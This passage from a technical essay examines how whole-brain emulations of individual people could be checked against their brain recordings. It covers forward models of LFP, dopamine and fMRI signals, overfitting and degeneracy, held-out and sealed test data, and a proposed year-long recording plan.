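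However, the current that leaves a neuron must equal the current that enters it elsewhere, so the contributions partly cancel. Suppose 1 nanoampere leaves a neuron 100 micrometres from the electrode and the same current enters it further away:

| Distance from electrode to where current enters | Voltage at electrode |
|---|---|
| 100 µm | 0 µV |
| 110 µm | 0.24 µV |
| 200 µm | 1.3 µV |
| 400 µm | 2.0 µV |

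The same current can produce almost no voltage or a substantial one, depending on the cell's shape and where its synapses are. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have long dendrites that keep the current flowing into the cell apart from the current flowing out. Cells whose dendrites spread evenly in all directions contribute very little.

Many simulated neurons, including those in Eon's fly, are single points, so each neuron's currents enter and leave at the same place and cancel completely. Mazzoni, Lindén and colleagues (2015), in *Computing the Local Field Potential (LFP) from Integrate-and-Fire Network Models*, looked for a simple way to estimate the local field potential from such neurons. They simulated 5,000 point neurons and fed the same synaptic inputs to 5,000 neurons with realistic shapes. They calculated the local field potential from the shaped neurons,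 then tested how well various quantities from the point neurons could predict it.

Firing rates explained only 51% of the variation in the voltage over time, averaged across recording depths. The average membrane voltage explained 69%, and the total size of the synaptic currents explained 83%. The best simple formula combined the excitatory currents from 6 milliseconds earlier with the present inhibitory currents:

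predicted voltage(t) = excitation(t − 6 ms) + 1.65 × inhibition(t)

Both currents count as positive in this formula. It explained more than 90% of the variation at a wide range of electrode positions, and it remained accurate when the researchers varied the shapes of the cells and the strength of the input.

That is impressive for such a simple formula, but the voltage it predicted came from another simulation, not from a brain. The formula applies where one population of pyramidal cells dominates. The nucleus accumbens has no such population, so the formula might fail in one of the places where recordings of value would be most useful. Mazzoni and colleagues also rescaled the voltages before comparing them, so the formula predicts when the voltage rises and falls but not by how many microvolts. Researchers could use it to tell that an emulation responds more to cake than to apples, but not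 that it wants both half as much as the original person did.

Studies of value mostly use high-frequency activity, which makes up only a small part of the voltage. A formula could explain 90% of the voltage's total variation and still get this part wrong, so researchers would have to test that part separately. *Horizontal cortical connections shape intrinsic traveling waves into feature-selective motifs* applies the formula to separate groups of 100 excitatory neurons and notes that this is a simplification, because each group produces an independent signal, whereas a real electrode picks up activity from an area whose size depends on the frequency.

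If an emulation kept the shapes of the scanned neurons, its builders would not need a substitute formula. They could calculate the voltage directly with software such as LFPy, which Mazzoni and colleagues used for their shaped neurons. If they simplified the neurons to points to save computing power, they would be less able to check the emulation against electrode recordings.

### From dopamine release to a voltammetry trace

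A synthetic dopamine trace needs a rule for how much dopamine neurons release and another for how quickly nearby cells remove it. The usual equation is:

d[DA]/dt = release − Vmax × [DA] / (Km + [DA])

[DA] is the concentration of dopamine outside the cells. Vmax is the maximum rate of uptake, and Km is the concentration at which uptake runs at half that rate. Because uptake has a maximum, the dopamine concentration rises proportionally more than release does. Suppose Vmax is 4 micromoles per litre per second and Km is 0.2 micromoles per litre. A steady release of 1 micromole per litre per second gives a concentration of 0.07 micromoles per litre, while a release of 2 gives 0.20, three times as much.

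Small errors in the settings can therefore have large effects. If the builders set Vmax to 3 when the person's was 4, a release of 2 would give a concentration of 0.40 instead of 0.20, and a faithful emulation would appear to have twice as much dopamine as the person. The builders would also need to know how much dopamine each spike releases, which can change with recent firing. The wiring diagram would not supply any of these numbers.

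The electrode then blurs the signal, because dopamine takes time to reach the carbon fibre and to leave it. A simple version is:

τₑ × dm/dt = [DA] − m

Here m is the reading and τₑ is how slowly the electrode responds. If τₑ were half a second and dopamine rose for 0.2 seconds, the reading would reach only about a third of the true rise. Researchers can measure τₑ in the laboratory by suddenly changing the dopamine concentration around a similar electrode. In Sands and colleagues' recordings, the responses to reward and punishment prediction errors started only about 0.2 seconds apart, so a timing error of that size in the synthetic trace could make one look like the other.

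The person's trace also contains errors from the program that estimates dopamine from the current, but the synthetic trace doesn't. To make the comparison fair, researchers could measure the program's errors on solutions of known dopamine concentration and add similar errors to the synthetic trace, although this would leave out errors that arise only in brain tissue.

### How much blood responses differ between people

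A forward model of functional MRI built for the average person might be badly wrong for a particular original. Handwerker, Ollinger and D'Esposito (2004) estimated the blood response of 20 people in four brain regions that handle vision and movement (*Variation of BOLD hemodynamic responses across subjects and brain regions*). The responses varied more between people than between regions. People whose response peaked late in one region also tended to peak late in some of the others, so part of the difference seems to come from the person rather than the region.

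They then simulated what happens when researchers assume the wrong response. Misjudging the start of the response by 2.5 seconds, which was within the range they observed, could make real activity undetectable. A one-second error barely affected detection but changed the estimated size of the activity. This smaller error would still matter when checking an emulation, because the strength of a value signal depends on the same kind of estimate.

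Differences within one brain can be just as large. Bailes, Gomez and colleagues (2023) note in *Resting-state fMRI signals contain spectral signatures of local hemodynamic response timing* that response times can differ by several seconds across the brain and vary even between neighbouring voxels. *Characterization of the blood oxygen level dependent hemodynamic response function* reports that responses in two small visual structures deep in the brain were weaker and more variable between people than those in the early visual cortex. The ventral striatum is also deep in the brain, so its responses might be similarly weak and variable, but this would need to be measured.

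*On the distinguishability of HRF models in fMRI* cites evidence that the blood response varies even within one person, between scanning sessions, tasks and bodily states. Some of the instability in reward signals between sessions may therefore come from blood vessels rather than changes in motivation.

### Measuring the blood response while the person is alive

The scan of the dead brain could show where the blood vessels ran, but probably not how readily they widened. Researchers would have to measure that while the person was alive.

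One way to measure how a person's blood vessels behave is to ask them to hold their breath in the scanner. Carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and widens the vessels, so blood flow increases throughout the brain with little change in oxygen use. The size and timing of the BOLD response then show how the vessels in each region respond. For people who cannot hold their breath long enough, *Hemodynamic Scaling of Task-Induced Signal Changes in Tumor Subjects* mentions breathing a gas mixture or injecting acetazolamide, a drug that widens blood vessels.

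Suppose the BOLD signal in Leila's ventral striatum rises by 2% when she holds her breath, compared with 3% in most people. The builders could reduce the strength of the forward model there by a third. Her emulation's synthetic responses would then be smaller for the same reason as her own real ones.

But Bailes and colleagues point out that a breath-hold tests only how well vessels respond to carbon dioxide, not the chemical steps by which active neurons increase their own blood supply. The correction also seems to work better for simple tasks. *Neural and vascular variability and the fMRI-BOLD response in normal aging* found that scaling by the breath-hold response reduced the variation between people much more in a movement task than in a cognitive one, where most of the variation seemed to come from neurons. So a breath-hold might help little with a task about value, though if the remaining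 variation is neural, researchers would want to keep it.

An ordinary resting scan may provide better information on timing. Bailes and colleagues had 15 people watch a flickering checkerboard and identified which voxels in their visual cortex responded quickly or slowly. In resting scans of the same 15 people, the strength of the fluctuations always fell more steeply with frequency in the slow voxels than in the fast ones, as expected if slow vessels smooth out rapid changes. The resting scans also predicted which voxels were fast or slow better than breath-hold delays did. But the method ranks voxels by speed and does not supply all the parameters of the balloon model. It also has not been validated in the vmPFC or ventral striatum, where no stimulus drives neurons as predictably as a checkerboard does in the visual cortex.

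### How a forward model can mislead

A wrong forward model can make a faithful emulation fail the comparison. Suppose the chance to win $5 raises activity in Leila's ventral striatum by 10 units, and each unit raises her BOLD signal by 0.06%, for a total of 0.6%. Activity in her emulation also rises by 10 units, but the builders use the average person's 0.09% per unit and get 0.9%, so the emulation seems to want money 50% more than Leila did.

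A flexible forward model can make a poor emulation look accurate. Suppose a second emulation produces only 5 units because it has lost half of Leila's interest in money. If the builders are allowed to adjust the forward model until the synthetic recordings match hers, they will choose 0.12% per unit and get exactly 0.6%, which hides the loss.

The balloon model leaves a lot of room for this kind of adjustment. *A tutorial on group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (2019) notes that changing α, the stiffness of the vessels, changes the height of the response. The builders could also adjust κ, γ, τ, E₀ and ε in every region. A single average response, measured every two seconds for 20 seconds, has only about ten points, so adjusting six parameters could make a poor prediction fit them much more closely.

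The builders would have much less freedom if they had to use the same settings for every item, because changing the gain cannot reorder someone's preferences. It could still hide a general loss of motivation, so they would need to set the gain using independent evidence.

Researchers could also measure how easily adjustments to the forward model can hide an emulation's errors. They could halve the emulation's response to reward, or swap in activity from a stranger's emulation, then let the builders adjust the forward model as usual. If the altered version's synthetic recordings matched the person's real ones as well as the unaltered version's did, a match would be very weak evidence that the emulation is accurate.

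### Testing the forward model on vision first

The forward model should first reproduce signals unrelated to value. Visual responses are a good choice because researchers can control them precisely and know roughly what the neurons should do. In Bailes and colleagues' experiment, a checkerboard flickered 12 times a second while its contrast rose and fell over 20 seconds. Leila could watch the same pattern during life, and her emulation could watch it later. If the emulation's synthetic signal peaked two seconds too early in the visual cortex, its builders would know something was wrong before they looked at its response to money.

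They would still have to work out whether the fault was in the forward model or in the emulation's visual system. Electrode recordings from the person could help, if there were any. If the emulation's voltages in the visual cortex matched the person's but its synthetic BOLD signal did not, the fault would more likely be in the forward model for blood flow.

A forward model that passes the visual test may still fail for value. *Beyond the canonical HRF*, which analyses scans taken during naturalistic viewing, reports that signals linked to sensory features fit the standard blood response well, while those linked to bodily and introspective features had more complex and delayed relationships. Value is probably more like the bodily and introspective features. Epp and colleagues also found voxels that followed the standard pattern in one task but not in another, so a forward model that works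 for one task may fail for another, even in the same voxel.

Researchers would therefore need a second check closer to the regions they care about. They could compare the timing of resting signals in the vmPFC and ventral striatum, or responses there to pictures that the person neither likes nor dislikes. These pictures would also work for electrodes in the OFC, if their contacts respond to pictures.

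Dopamine is harder to check, because it responds to surprise and movement as well as reward. The best available check might be to have the person repeat a simple movement many times for no reward. Even then, an error could come from the simulated neurons, the uptake equation or the electrode, and the trace alone would not show which.

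## Fitting an emulation to some recordings and testing it on others

The recordings that builders use to adjust an emulation are called calibration data. An emulation could match these recordings well and still fail to predict new ones. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a safer method, which is to test the emulation on held-out data, meaning recordings that the builders never use while making it.

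### Why a perfect fit can mean very little

Suppose Grace looks at 20 things in a scanner, and researchers score her vmPFC's response to each one. A model with 20 free parameters (numbers that the builders can adjust) can reproduce all 20 scores exactly, even if it works nothing like Grace's brain. In the simplest case, each parameter stores one score, and the model can't predict how Grace would respond to a 21st item.

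A model with fewer parameters can also look much better than it is. In an ordinary regression with a constant, predictors made of pure noise would explain this much of the variance in Grace's 20 scores, on average:

| Noise predictors | Variance explained in the fitted scores | Variance explained in new scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | None |
| 10 | 53% | None |
| 19 | 100% | None |

An emulation would have far more parameters than this, but its builders could not set them freely because the scan would fix which neurons connect to which. How well that protects against overfitting depends on how many different brains could share the same wiring and produce the same recordings.

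### Different circuits with the same activity

Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different sets of parameters produce nearly the same activity. The classic example is the pyloric rhythm of crabs and lobsters, in which a few neurons that control the stomach fire in bursts, one after another. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed that many different sets of parameters gave a model of this circuit almost the same rhythm.

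The version of the circuit in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* has three model cells, seven synapses and nine kinds of electrical current in each cell. Even this small circuit has far more parameters than the rhythm has measurable features, so many different circuits must produce the same output. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* makes this argument, and adds that disturbing the circuits can reveal differences between them. For example, injecting current can shift the timing of the rhythm in a way that depends on the strength of particular connections.

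In the study of the three-cell model, changes in synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changes in the cells' own currents did. If human reward circuits are similar, they would be harder to emulate, because electron microscopy shows synapses much more clearly than ion channels.

Degeneracy could hide a change in motives. In the earlier example, Ben and his emulation had the same resting signal despite different dopamine levels, and only a drug revealed the difference.

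### How far wiring fixes activity

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of how much researchers can learn from a connectome without knowing the properties of individual neurons. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* describes their method, which uses two artificial networks. The "teacher" stands for a real brain. The "student" has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, and the researchers train it to reproduce the teacher's activity.

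They found that the connectome was often not enough to determine how a network behaved, even when the network performed a specific task. But according to a summary of their talk at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity. Their theory can also indicate which neurons would be most useful to record.

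This is encouraging, but recordings from a person would be much less informative than those from the teacher. Surgical teams can record about 100 of a person's 86 billion neurons, at sites chosen for medical reasons. The student also started with perfect wiring, whereas a scan would contain tracing errors. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (2017), Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues call realistic models of spiking networks "necessarily underconstrained", even with the best available data on connections.

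Knowing what a circuit is for can help to fill the gap. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined the fly's wiring with a task its visual system has to perform, and compared their predictions of neural activity with measurements from 26 studies. This approach seems harder to apply to motives, because people want different things, whereas all flies need to detect motion. If builders trained an emulation's reward circuits to win as much money as possible, the emulation might gamble sensibly but have none of the original person's tastes.

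### Predicting the activity of a zebrafish brain

The best working example of a whole-brain held-out test comes from a larval zebrafish. In *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons for about two hours while the fish experienced nine visual conditions, such as flashes and moving stripes. About once a second, the microscope measured calcium, which rises when neurons fire.

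Competing models receive either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and must predict the next half minute. In eight of the nine conditions, 70% of the data is for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for the final test. Models never train on the ninth condition, so it tests whether they can predict activity in a new condition.

Most models did better than assuming that each neuron would continue at its recent average. A stronger baseline was the average response each neuron had given to the same stimulus earlier. When the models had only four seconds of activity to work from, 53 of 120 runs beat this baseline at predicting the last step of the half minute. An emulation of Grace should have to beat a similar baseline, the average person's responses. If it predicts her responses no better than they do, it has not captured anything personal about her.

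In the ninth condition, one model did badly because it relied on information about the stimulus, which was now unfamiliar. The best model overall, which worked directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain, kept its advantage only for predictions one step ahead.

Progress since then has been modest, at least in the published results for short-range prediction. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues used an automated search to write new models, but the best one from their initial experiment did not beat the video model. *Aster* (2026) reports using another automated search to match the video model's average error of 0.0182 for predictions one step ahead, with 1/190 of the computing power. Even a perfect model would make some errors because brain activity is partly random, but nobody knows how much lower the error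 could go.

None of these models is an emulation, and they were built without the fish's wiring diagram. Researchers have imaged the same fish's brain at the level of synapses, but Google Research's *ZAPBench* website lists the connectome as "forthcoming".

#### A model that passed the wrong test

Researchers cannot check whether a successful model of a real fish has the right mechanism, because nobody knows the mechanism. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, therefore used a simulated fish whose circuit they knew completely. It had 36 neural units and watched stripes move in four patterns. An automated search wrote models using three of the patterns, and the researchers withheld the fourth.

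On held-out stretches of the three familiar patterns, the best model's average error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods. Its predictions became much worse on the fourth pattern. The model had failed to recover most of the connections that carried visual information forward, and relied instead on connections that the fish did not have among its later neurons.

The researchers then repeated the search with a list of which connections existed, but not their strengths. The best model from this search worked well on the new pattern. It also recovered which connections were excitatory or inhibitory and their relative strengths, with an error more than 30 times smaller than before. Knowing the wiring can therefore help a great deal, although this circuit was small and had no unrecorded neurons and very little noise.

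One of their results shows how a good emulation could be wrongly rejected. When they ran the true circuit without its visual input, it predicted the fish's activity worse than a simple average did. A good emulation of a person could fail in the same way if researchers left out something that had affected the person, such as hunger or the noise of the scanner.

### The Digital Brain

The human-scale model mentioned at the beginning, with 86 billion simplified neurons, shows how hard it can be to interpret a fit. It comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, where researchers call it the Digital Brain or Digital Twin Brain. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Lu, Du and colleagues based it on MRI scans of one of the authors. The amount of grey matter in each voxel determined its number of neurons, and scans of nerve fibre bundles determined the likely connections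 between voxels.

They first fitted the strengths of the model's synapses to the person's BOLD signals at rest. To limit the number of parameters, they assumed that the synaptic strengths of neurons of the same type in the same small area were drawn from one distribution. Their program updated these distributions as it moved through the scan, so the model could keep adjusting to the signal. They converted the simulated firing into BOLD signals with the balloon model.

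The same person then looked at 30 pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant each one was. The researchers adjusted the current entering the model's primary visual cortex until the simulated signal there matched the real one. They left everything else in the model as it was at rest and let the activity spread.

| Comparison with the person | What the researchers had fitted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
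| BOLD signal at rest, whole brain | The same signal | 0.93 |
| BOLD signal during the task, primary visual cortex | The same signal | 0.98 |
| BOLD signal during the task, whole brain | Only the visual cortex | 0.53 |
| BOLD signal during the task, subcortex | Only the visual cortex | 0.37 |
| Pleasantness ratings | The visual cortex, and a formula linking the real scans to the ratings | 0.575 |

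The two highest correlations are for data used to fit the model. The 0.53 correlation is more interesting, because the researchers did not refit the rest of the brain for the task. Other accounts give higher figures. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, report a correlation over 0.65 on a visual rating task, and Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.75 for the cortex.

But even the 0.53 does not come from fully held-out data, because the model received a close copy of the signal from the real visual cortex during the same scan. That copy would include the timing of the pictures and perhaps traces of breathing and head movement, all of which can affect many brain areas at once. Sending it through almost any reasonable set of connections might produce some resemblance to the real activity in other areas. The subcortex, which includes the striatum, had one of the lowest correlations.

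Predicting pleasantness ratings is the closest anyone has come to testing value in a model of this kind. The researchers trained a formula to predict the ratings from the person's real brain activity, then applied it to the model's activity. They seem to have used the same 30 trials for both steps. Since the model's visual cortex was almost a copy of the person's, the formula could have recovered some of the ratings from the visual cortex alone, even if the model had no preferences of its own.

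With so few trials, the correlation is also imprecise. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.435 to 0.688, but the usual formula gives about 0.27 to 0.77.

The model might therefore have captured something about this person, or it might have done just as well with somebody else's brain structure. Researchers could find out by giving the same visual input to models built from several people's scans and checking whether this person's model matched best. They should also fit the visual input and train the formula on some trials, then predict the ratings on others. *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain* (2024) describes a related model with 9.45 million neurons. Its input currents are fitted to BOLD signals in each region, which makes it even easier for the model to match a scan without having the right mechanisms.

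### Easier and harder tests

A held-out test is severe if a faulty emulation would probably fail it. The tests below run roughly from the least severe to the most:

| Held-out data | How a faulty emulation could still pass |
|---|---|
| New trials from a session used for fitting | It matches the person's mood or the scanner noise on that day |
| A new session of the same task | It has the right responses to familiar items and no others |
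| A new task | Its builders adjusted the forward model to hide an error that affects every task |
| A different kind of recording | It produces the right activity in ordinary conditions, but for the wrong reasons |
| The response to an intervention | The intervention does not affect the faulty part |

The order is not strict. Replacing crisps with chocolate barely changes the task, and recordings from the chocolate version might be easier to predict than recordings from the original task a year later.

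Interventions, such as the drug and hunger tests described earlier, are severe tests because they can expose degeneracy. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fitted to neural activity could predict what happened when light switched neurons on or off. Adding some realistic features, such as spiking neurons and separate connection patterns for excitatory and inhibitory cells, improved the predictions in simulated data and in recordings from mice.

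To see how much a test's severity matters, suppose researchers initially think an emulation is equally likely to be faithful or faulty. On new trials from the same session, a faithful emulation might pass 95% of the time and a faulty one 80%. Passing would then raise the chance that the emulation is faithful from 50% to only 54% (0.95/(0.95 + 0.80)). On a new task, a faithful emulation might pass 80% of the time and a faulty one 20%, so passing would raise the chance from 50% to 80%.

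These percentages are invented, but they illustrate that a faithful emulation will fail severe tests more often than easy ones. A different kind of recording needs a different forward model, and an intervention needs a realistic simulated dose. If either is wrong, the emulation can fail even if it is faithful. Researchers should therefore start with the easier tests, since an emulation that cannot predict new trials from the same session is unlikely to do better on anything else.

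### How held-out data leak into an emulation

Held-out data can influence an emulation even if its builders never deliberately fit it to them. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage.

If the recordings used for fitting and testing share noise, an emulation can seem to match the person better than it does. In the rough illustration based on the Night Owls scans, half of the variance came from something particular to the session. If builders fitted an emulation to one half of a run and tested it on the other, most of the agreement could reflect the person's state that evening. They should use each session only for fitting or only for testing, and preferably leave some weeks between the two sets.

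Repeated testing also causes leakage. If a faulty emulation has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and the builders test 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Builders may do this without realising it. An engineer who sees a disappointing result, changes the dopamine model and runs the test again has begun to use the held-out data for calibration. ZAPBench reserves 10% of its data for choosing between models, partly to avoid this problem, but the reserve helps only if people don't check the final test set while they are still making changes.

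Researchers can also choose the analysis that makes the results look best. In the Digital Brain, the simulated signal lagged slightly behind the real one, so the researchers picked the delay that gave the highest average correlation at rest. This may have raised the 0.93 a little. They rightly kept the same delay for the picture task. For a test of value, researchers would have to fix much more in advance, including the brain regions, the time window, the method of removing noise and the passing score.

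### What to hold back

Every recording the builders withhold is one they cannot use to improve the emulation, and the person can never make another. If someone had recorded 24 sessions of a value task, the Spearman-Brown formula gives these reliabilities for the average of all or some of them:

| Sessions averaged | Single-session ICC of 0.10 | Single-session ICC of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
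| 16 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

The builders could withhold eight sessions of the more stable signal without making the fit much worse, and those sessions would make a reasonably good test. Withholding eight sessions of the less stable signal would harm the fit more, and those sessions would be too unreliable to test much.

The strictest approach would be to fit the emulation only on tasks that have little to do with value, such as watching patterns, moving a hand or remembering words, and save all the value tasks for the test. If the emulation then responded to money, food and family as the person had, that would be very strong evidence, because its builders could not have produced those responses by fitting them.

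But this test might be too demanding, because tasks without rewards may not reveal how sensitive the emulation's reward circuits should be. A failure might only mean that nobody had calibrated them. Dopamine can respond to surprise and movement even when there is nothing to win, so the builders could still use surprising but unrewarded events to calibrate parts of the dopamine system.

A mixed split would put some value recordings in each set. Dividing them by motive would be better than dividing them at random. The builders could fit the emulation on money and snacks, for instance, then test it on charity, the person's children and things they fear. If the brain puts all of these on a common scale, calibrating that scale with money should help with the other motives. If it uses separate codes for some goods, as McNamee and colleagues' results suggest, the builders would need a few recordings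 of each kind of motive for calibration and others for testing.

A reader might object that most builders would probably want the mixed split because it gives them the better emulation. In principle, they could have both that emulation and a strict test by building two versions from the same scan. They would fit the first without any value recordings and test it as strictly as possible. If it passed, they would fit the second with the mixed split and give that version the person's name. The first version's success would support the scan and the construction method, but the second would still need its own test, since extra fitting can introduce new errors. The first version might also be a person, and the builders would have to decide what happened to it afterwards.

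### Sealing the test recordings

Builders would be under pressure to look at the held-out recordings, particularly if a family or a paying customer were waiting. The simplest protection is to deny them access. Before the scan, the person's doctors could give the recordings to an independent party, such as a university or a court, and the builders would receive only the calibration data.

When the emulation was ready, the builders would submit a fixed copy, the forward model and the planned analysis. The independent party would run the test and publish the result, whether good or bad. The party could also include unlabelled recordings from several strangers, so that the emulation had to match the right person.

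Once the builders know a test's result in any detail, the recordings used in it are no longer fully held out. The independent party could therefore divide the held-out recordings into several sealed sets and open one for each major version of the emulation. With three sets, the builders would get only three attempts, which would give them a good reason to use each one carefully.

Someone would have to check the quality of the sealed recordings while the person was still alive to repeat a bad session, and the checker should have no part in building the emulation. If human emulation is a few decades away, recordings made today would also have to stay readable after their file formats fall out of use, and perhaps after the organisation holding them closes.

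The emulation itself could leak some of the test data, because it would remember doing the tasks. It could tell the builders which foods it had rated highly or which gambles it had refused, but not how its original's striatum had responded.

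## What would have to be recorded before the scan

These tests would need recordings of one person responding repeatedly, over a year or more, to the things they care about most. Nobody has made such recordings yet, but researchers have scanned a few volunteers for long enough to show how much of this is practical.

### The most heavily scanned people

In dense sampling, researchers scan a few people for many hours each:

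| Project | People | Functional MRI per person | Tasks involving reward or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight Scan Club | 10 | About 15 hours | None |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 8 | About 30 to 47 hours | None |
| Individual Brain Charting | About 12 | Up to 40 hours so far | Pleasantness ratings, gambling, reward processing |
| Courtois NeuroMod | 6 | About 200 hours | Gambling, repeated 15 times |
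| Night Owls Scan Club | 4 | About 5.5 hours of reward tasks | Two tasks, repeated up to 12 times |

The Midnight Scan Club held ten 90-minute functional sessions per person, each starting at midnight, according to *Precision dynamical mapping using topological data analysis reveals a hub-like transition state*. The tasks listed in *Hemodynamic matrix factorization for functional magnetic resonance imaging* involved movement, spatial and verbal judgements, and memory.

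Volunteers for the Natural Scenes Dataset looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, most of them three times, and pressed a button if they had seen one before. *Unveiling the functional specialisation of human white matter circuits with naturalistic stimuli* reports that each session had 12 to 14 five-minute runs. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* reports that there were 30 to 40 sessions over a year and that some people dropped out early.

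Individual Brain Charting, a French project that began in 2014, has the widest range of tasks. Ponce, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) count 67 in *Individual Brain Charting*, including breath-holding and a flickering checkerboard, both of which could help to calibrate a forward model. In an earlier release, described by Pinho, Amadon and colleagues (2020) in *Individual Brain Charting dataset extension*, volunteers rated 480 foods, paintings, faces and houses in one session. But no item appeared twice, and the project does not systematically repeat its tasks, so the data cannot show whether someone's response to a particular painting is stable. The rating scale also did not separate "unpleasant" from "indifferent", since the lowest rating could mean either.

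The six volunteers of Courtois NeuroMod, a project in Montreal, are the most extensively scanned people to date, according to St-Laurent, Pinsard and colleagues (2026) in *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience*. Four of them came back 33 to 36 times, usually a week apart, for a single picture-memory task. According to the project's documentation, participants also repeated a standard set of seven tasks 15 times. *Modelling low-dimensional interacting brain networks reveals organising principle in human cognition* lists gambling among the seven. Researchers could use the gambling scans to estimate how much each person's reward response varies, although all seven tasks together took only about 40 minutes each time.

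The Night Owls volunteers spent about half an hour per session on reward tasks. Mattoni and colleagues found that split-half reliability in the ventral striatum stopped improving after about 25 reward trials. They recommend nearly 50 trials in total, because researchers also need trials without rewards for comparison. These take less than eight minutes, so adding sessions is probably better than making each one longer.

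Age and illness may be a bigger obstacle than the number of hours. *Excessive censoring degrades individual-specific cortical parcellations and personalized TMS targets* pooled data from 50 densely sampled adults in eight datasets, all of them healthy, with an average age of 32 and the oldest 56. Even young volunteers may not be suitable. *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions* describes a project of eight sessions per person in which researchers treated the first session or two as a trial and did not invite two of the ten people back. Someone who starts only when they are dying may not manage even a few sessions.

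### A proposed recording plan

Nobody has tried the plan proposed here. It has 24 sessions spread over a year, enough to average out many of the fluctuations in a person's signals and still leave eight sessions for testing.

| Recording | What it fixes | Amount | Could a healthy person have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing and rating personal items | What the person wants most, and what they dislike or fear | 25 minutes in every session (10 hours) | Yes |
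| Choices between the items | Whether the signals predict choices, and how firm each preference is | 10 minutes in every session (4 hours), plus bids and effort tasks outside the scanner | Yes |
| Learning task with gains and losses | Learning rate; responses to reward and expectation | 15 minutes in every session (6 hours) | Yes |
| The items again after a meal | How hunger changes what the person wants | 25 minutes in 12 sessions (5 hours) | Yes |
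| Ratings and bodily measures | The state in which to test the emulation | A few minutes in every session | Yes |
| Breath-holding, checkerboard and rest | The blood response, for the forward model | 35 minutes in 6 sessions (3.5 hours) | Yes, if they can hold their breath |
| Follow-up sessions | Changes before the scan | 4 sessions a year | Yes, while their health allows |
| Intracranial EEG | Fast electrical activity at a few sites | Whatever time treatment allows | No |
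| Voltammetry | Dopamine at one or two sites | Usually up to 30 minutes during surgery | No |

The first year would take about 28.5 hours of scanning, less than several projects have already done. With another half hour per session for setup, and at an assumed $600 per hour of scanner time, the year would cost about $24,000, not including staff. Paying the person at Individual Brain Charting's rate of 80 euros per MRI acquisition would add little.

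Checking that an emulation resembles the right person would cost much more, because researchers need similar recordings from other people. Scanning 19 others as thoroughly would cost over $450,000. People who all wanted to be emulated could reduce this cost by serving as one another's comparisons.

#### Which kind of scan to use

Many modern scanners save time by imaging several slices of the brain at once, which is known as multi-band scanning. All the projects in the table except the Midnight Scan Club used it, at least for the tasks described here. But it may be a bad choice for measuring reward signals.

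In *Multi-band FMRI compromises detection of mesolimbic reward responses*, Srirangarajan, Mortazavi and colleagues (2021) combined 44 studies of the monetary incentive delay task, with 5,005 participants. In the nucleus accumbens, the average effect size for anticipating a gain was 2.39 with single-band scanning and 0.64 with multi-band scanning. Only nine of the studies used multi-band scanning, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the gap in effect size remained after the researchers adjusted for age, date, sample size and one scanner setting. They also scanned 12 people with both methods and concluded that extra noise could explain the weaker multi-band signals.

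Reducing noise in the striatum should make the measure of one person more reliable, although a stronger group effect does not guarantee this. But single-band scans are slower and often less detailed. The single-band scans of those 12 people had voxels 3.4 millimetres wide, compared with 1.5 millimetres in Individual Brain Charting, and could miss fine patterns in the vmPFC. A reasonable compromise might be to use single-band scanning for the learning task and compare both methods for the items in a pilot session.

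### Choosing what to show

Suppose Helen wants to be emulated. Before the first session, she chooses the 20 things that matter most to her, including her two children, the hospice where she volunteers, swimming in the sea, her savings and her fear of dementia. She also lists 80 less important items, such as foods, sums of money, acquaintances and charities, including many she dislikes. In each session, she sees each of the 20 main items four times, each of the other 80 once, and 20 items she has never seen before.

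By the end of the year, Helen will have seen each main item 96 times, not counting the repeats after meals. The volunteers in Levy and colleagues' study saw each item 11 times, so if the noise is independent from one viewing to the next, the noise in Helen's averages would be about a third as large as in theirs. Researchers should use many different photographs of each item, both to keep her interested and to avoid measuring her response to one particular photograph.

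The recordings should also include Helen's responses to familiar people she does not care about, such as a newsreader. An emulation might recognise her daughter without loving her, and researchers could mistake its response to a familiar face for love. Strangers' responses to the daughter would not be a useful comparison because they would not recognise her, so researchers would need some shared items, such as foods and well-known charities, to compare Helen with other people.

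The rating scale should run from strong dislike through indifference to strong liking. Helen should also rate how much she enjoys some real rewards as she receives them, since how much a person wants something can differ from how much they enjoy it.

Helen's sessions should vary by time of day. The Midnight Scan Club and the Night Owls project each kept to one part of the day, so neither could show how people's responses differed at other times. Helen would rate her mood, hunger and alertness several times per session and report her sleep, caffeine and medication. Researchers could also record her heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance, as St-Laurent and colleagues did. In the Night Owls project, average mood barely changed between sessions, which made the effects of mood hard to detect. Mattoni and colleagues suggest adding ratings from everyday life, which could help researchers schedule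 Helen's sessions on both good and bad days.

### Giving the emulation an equivalent task

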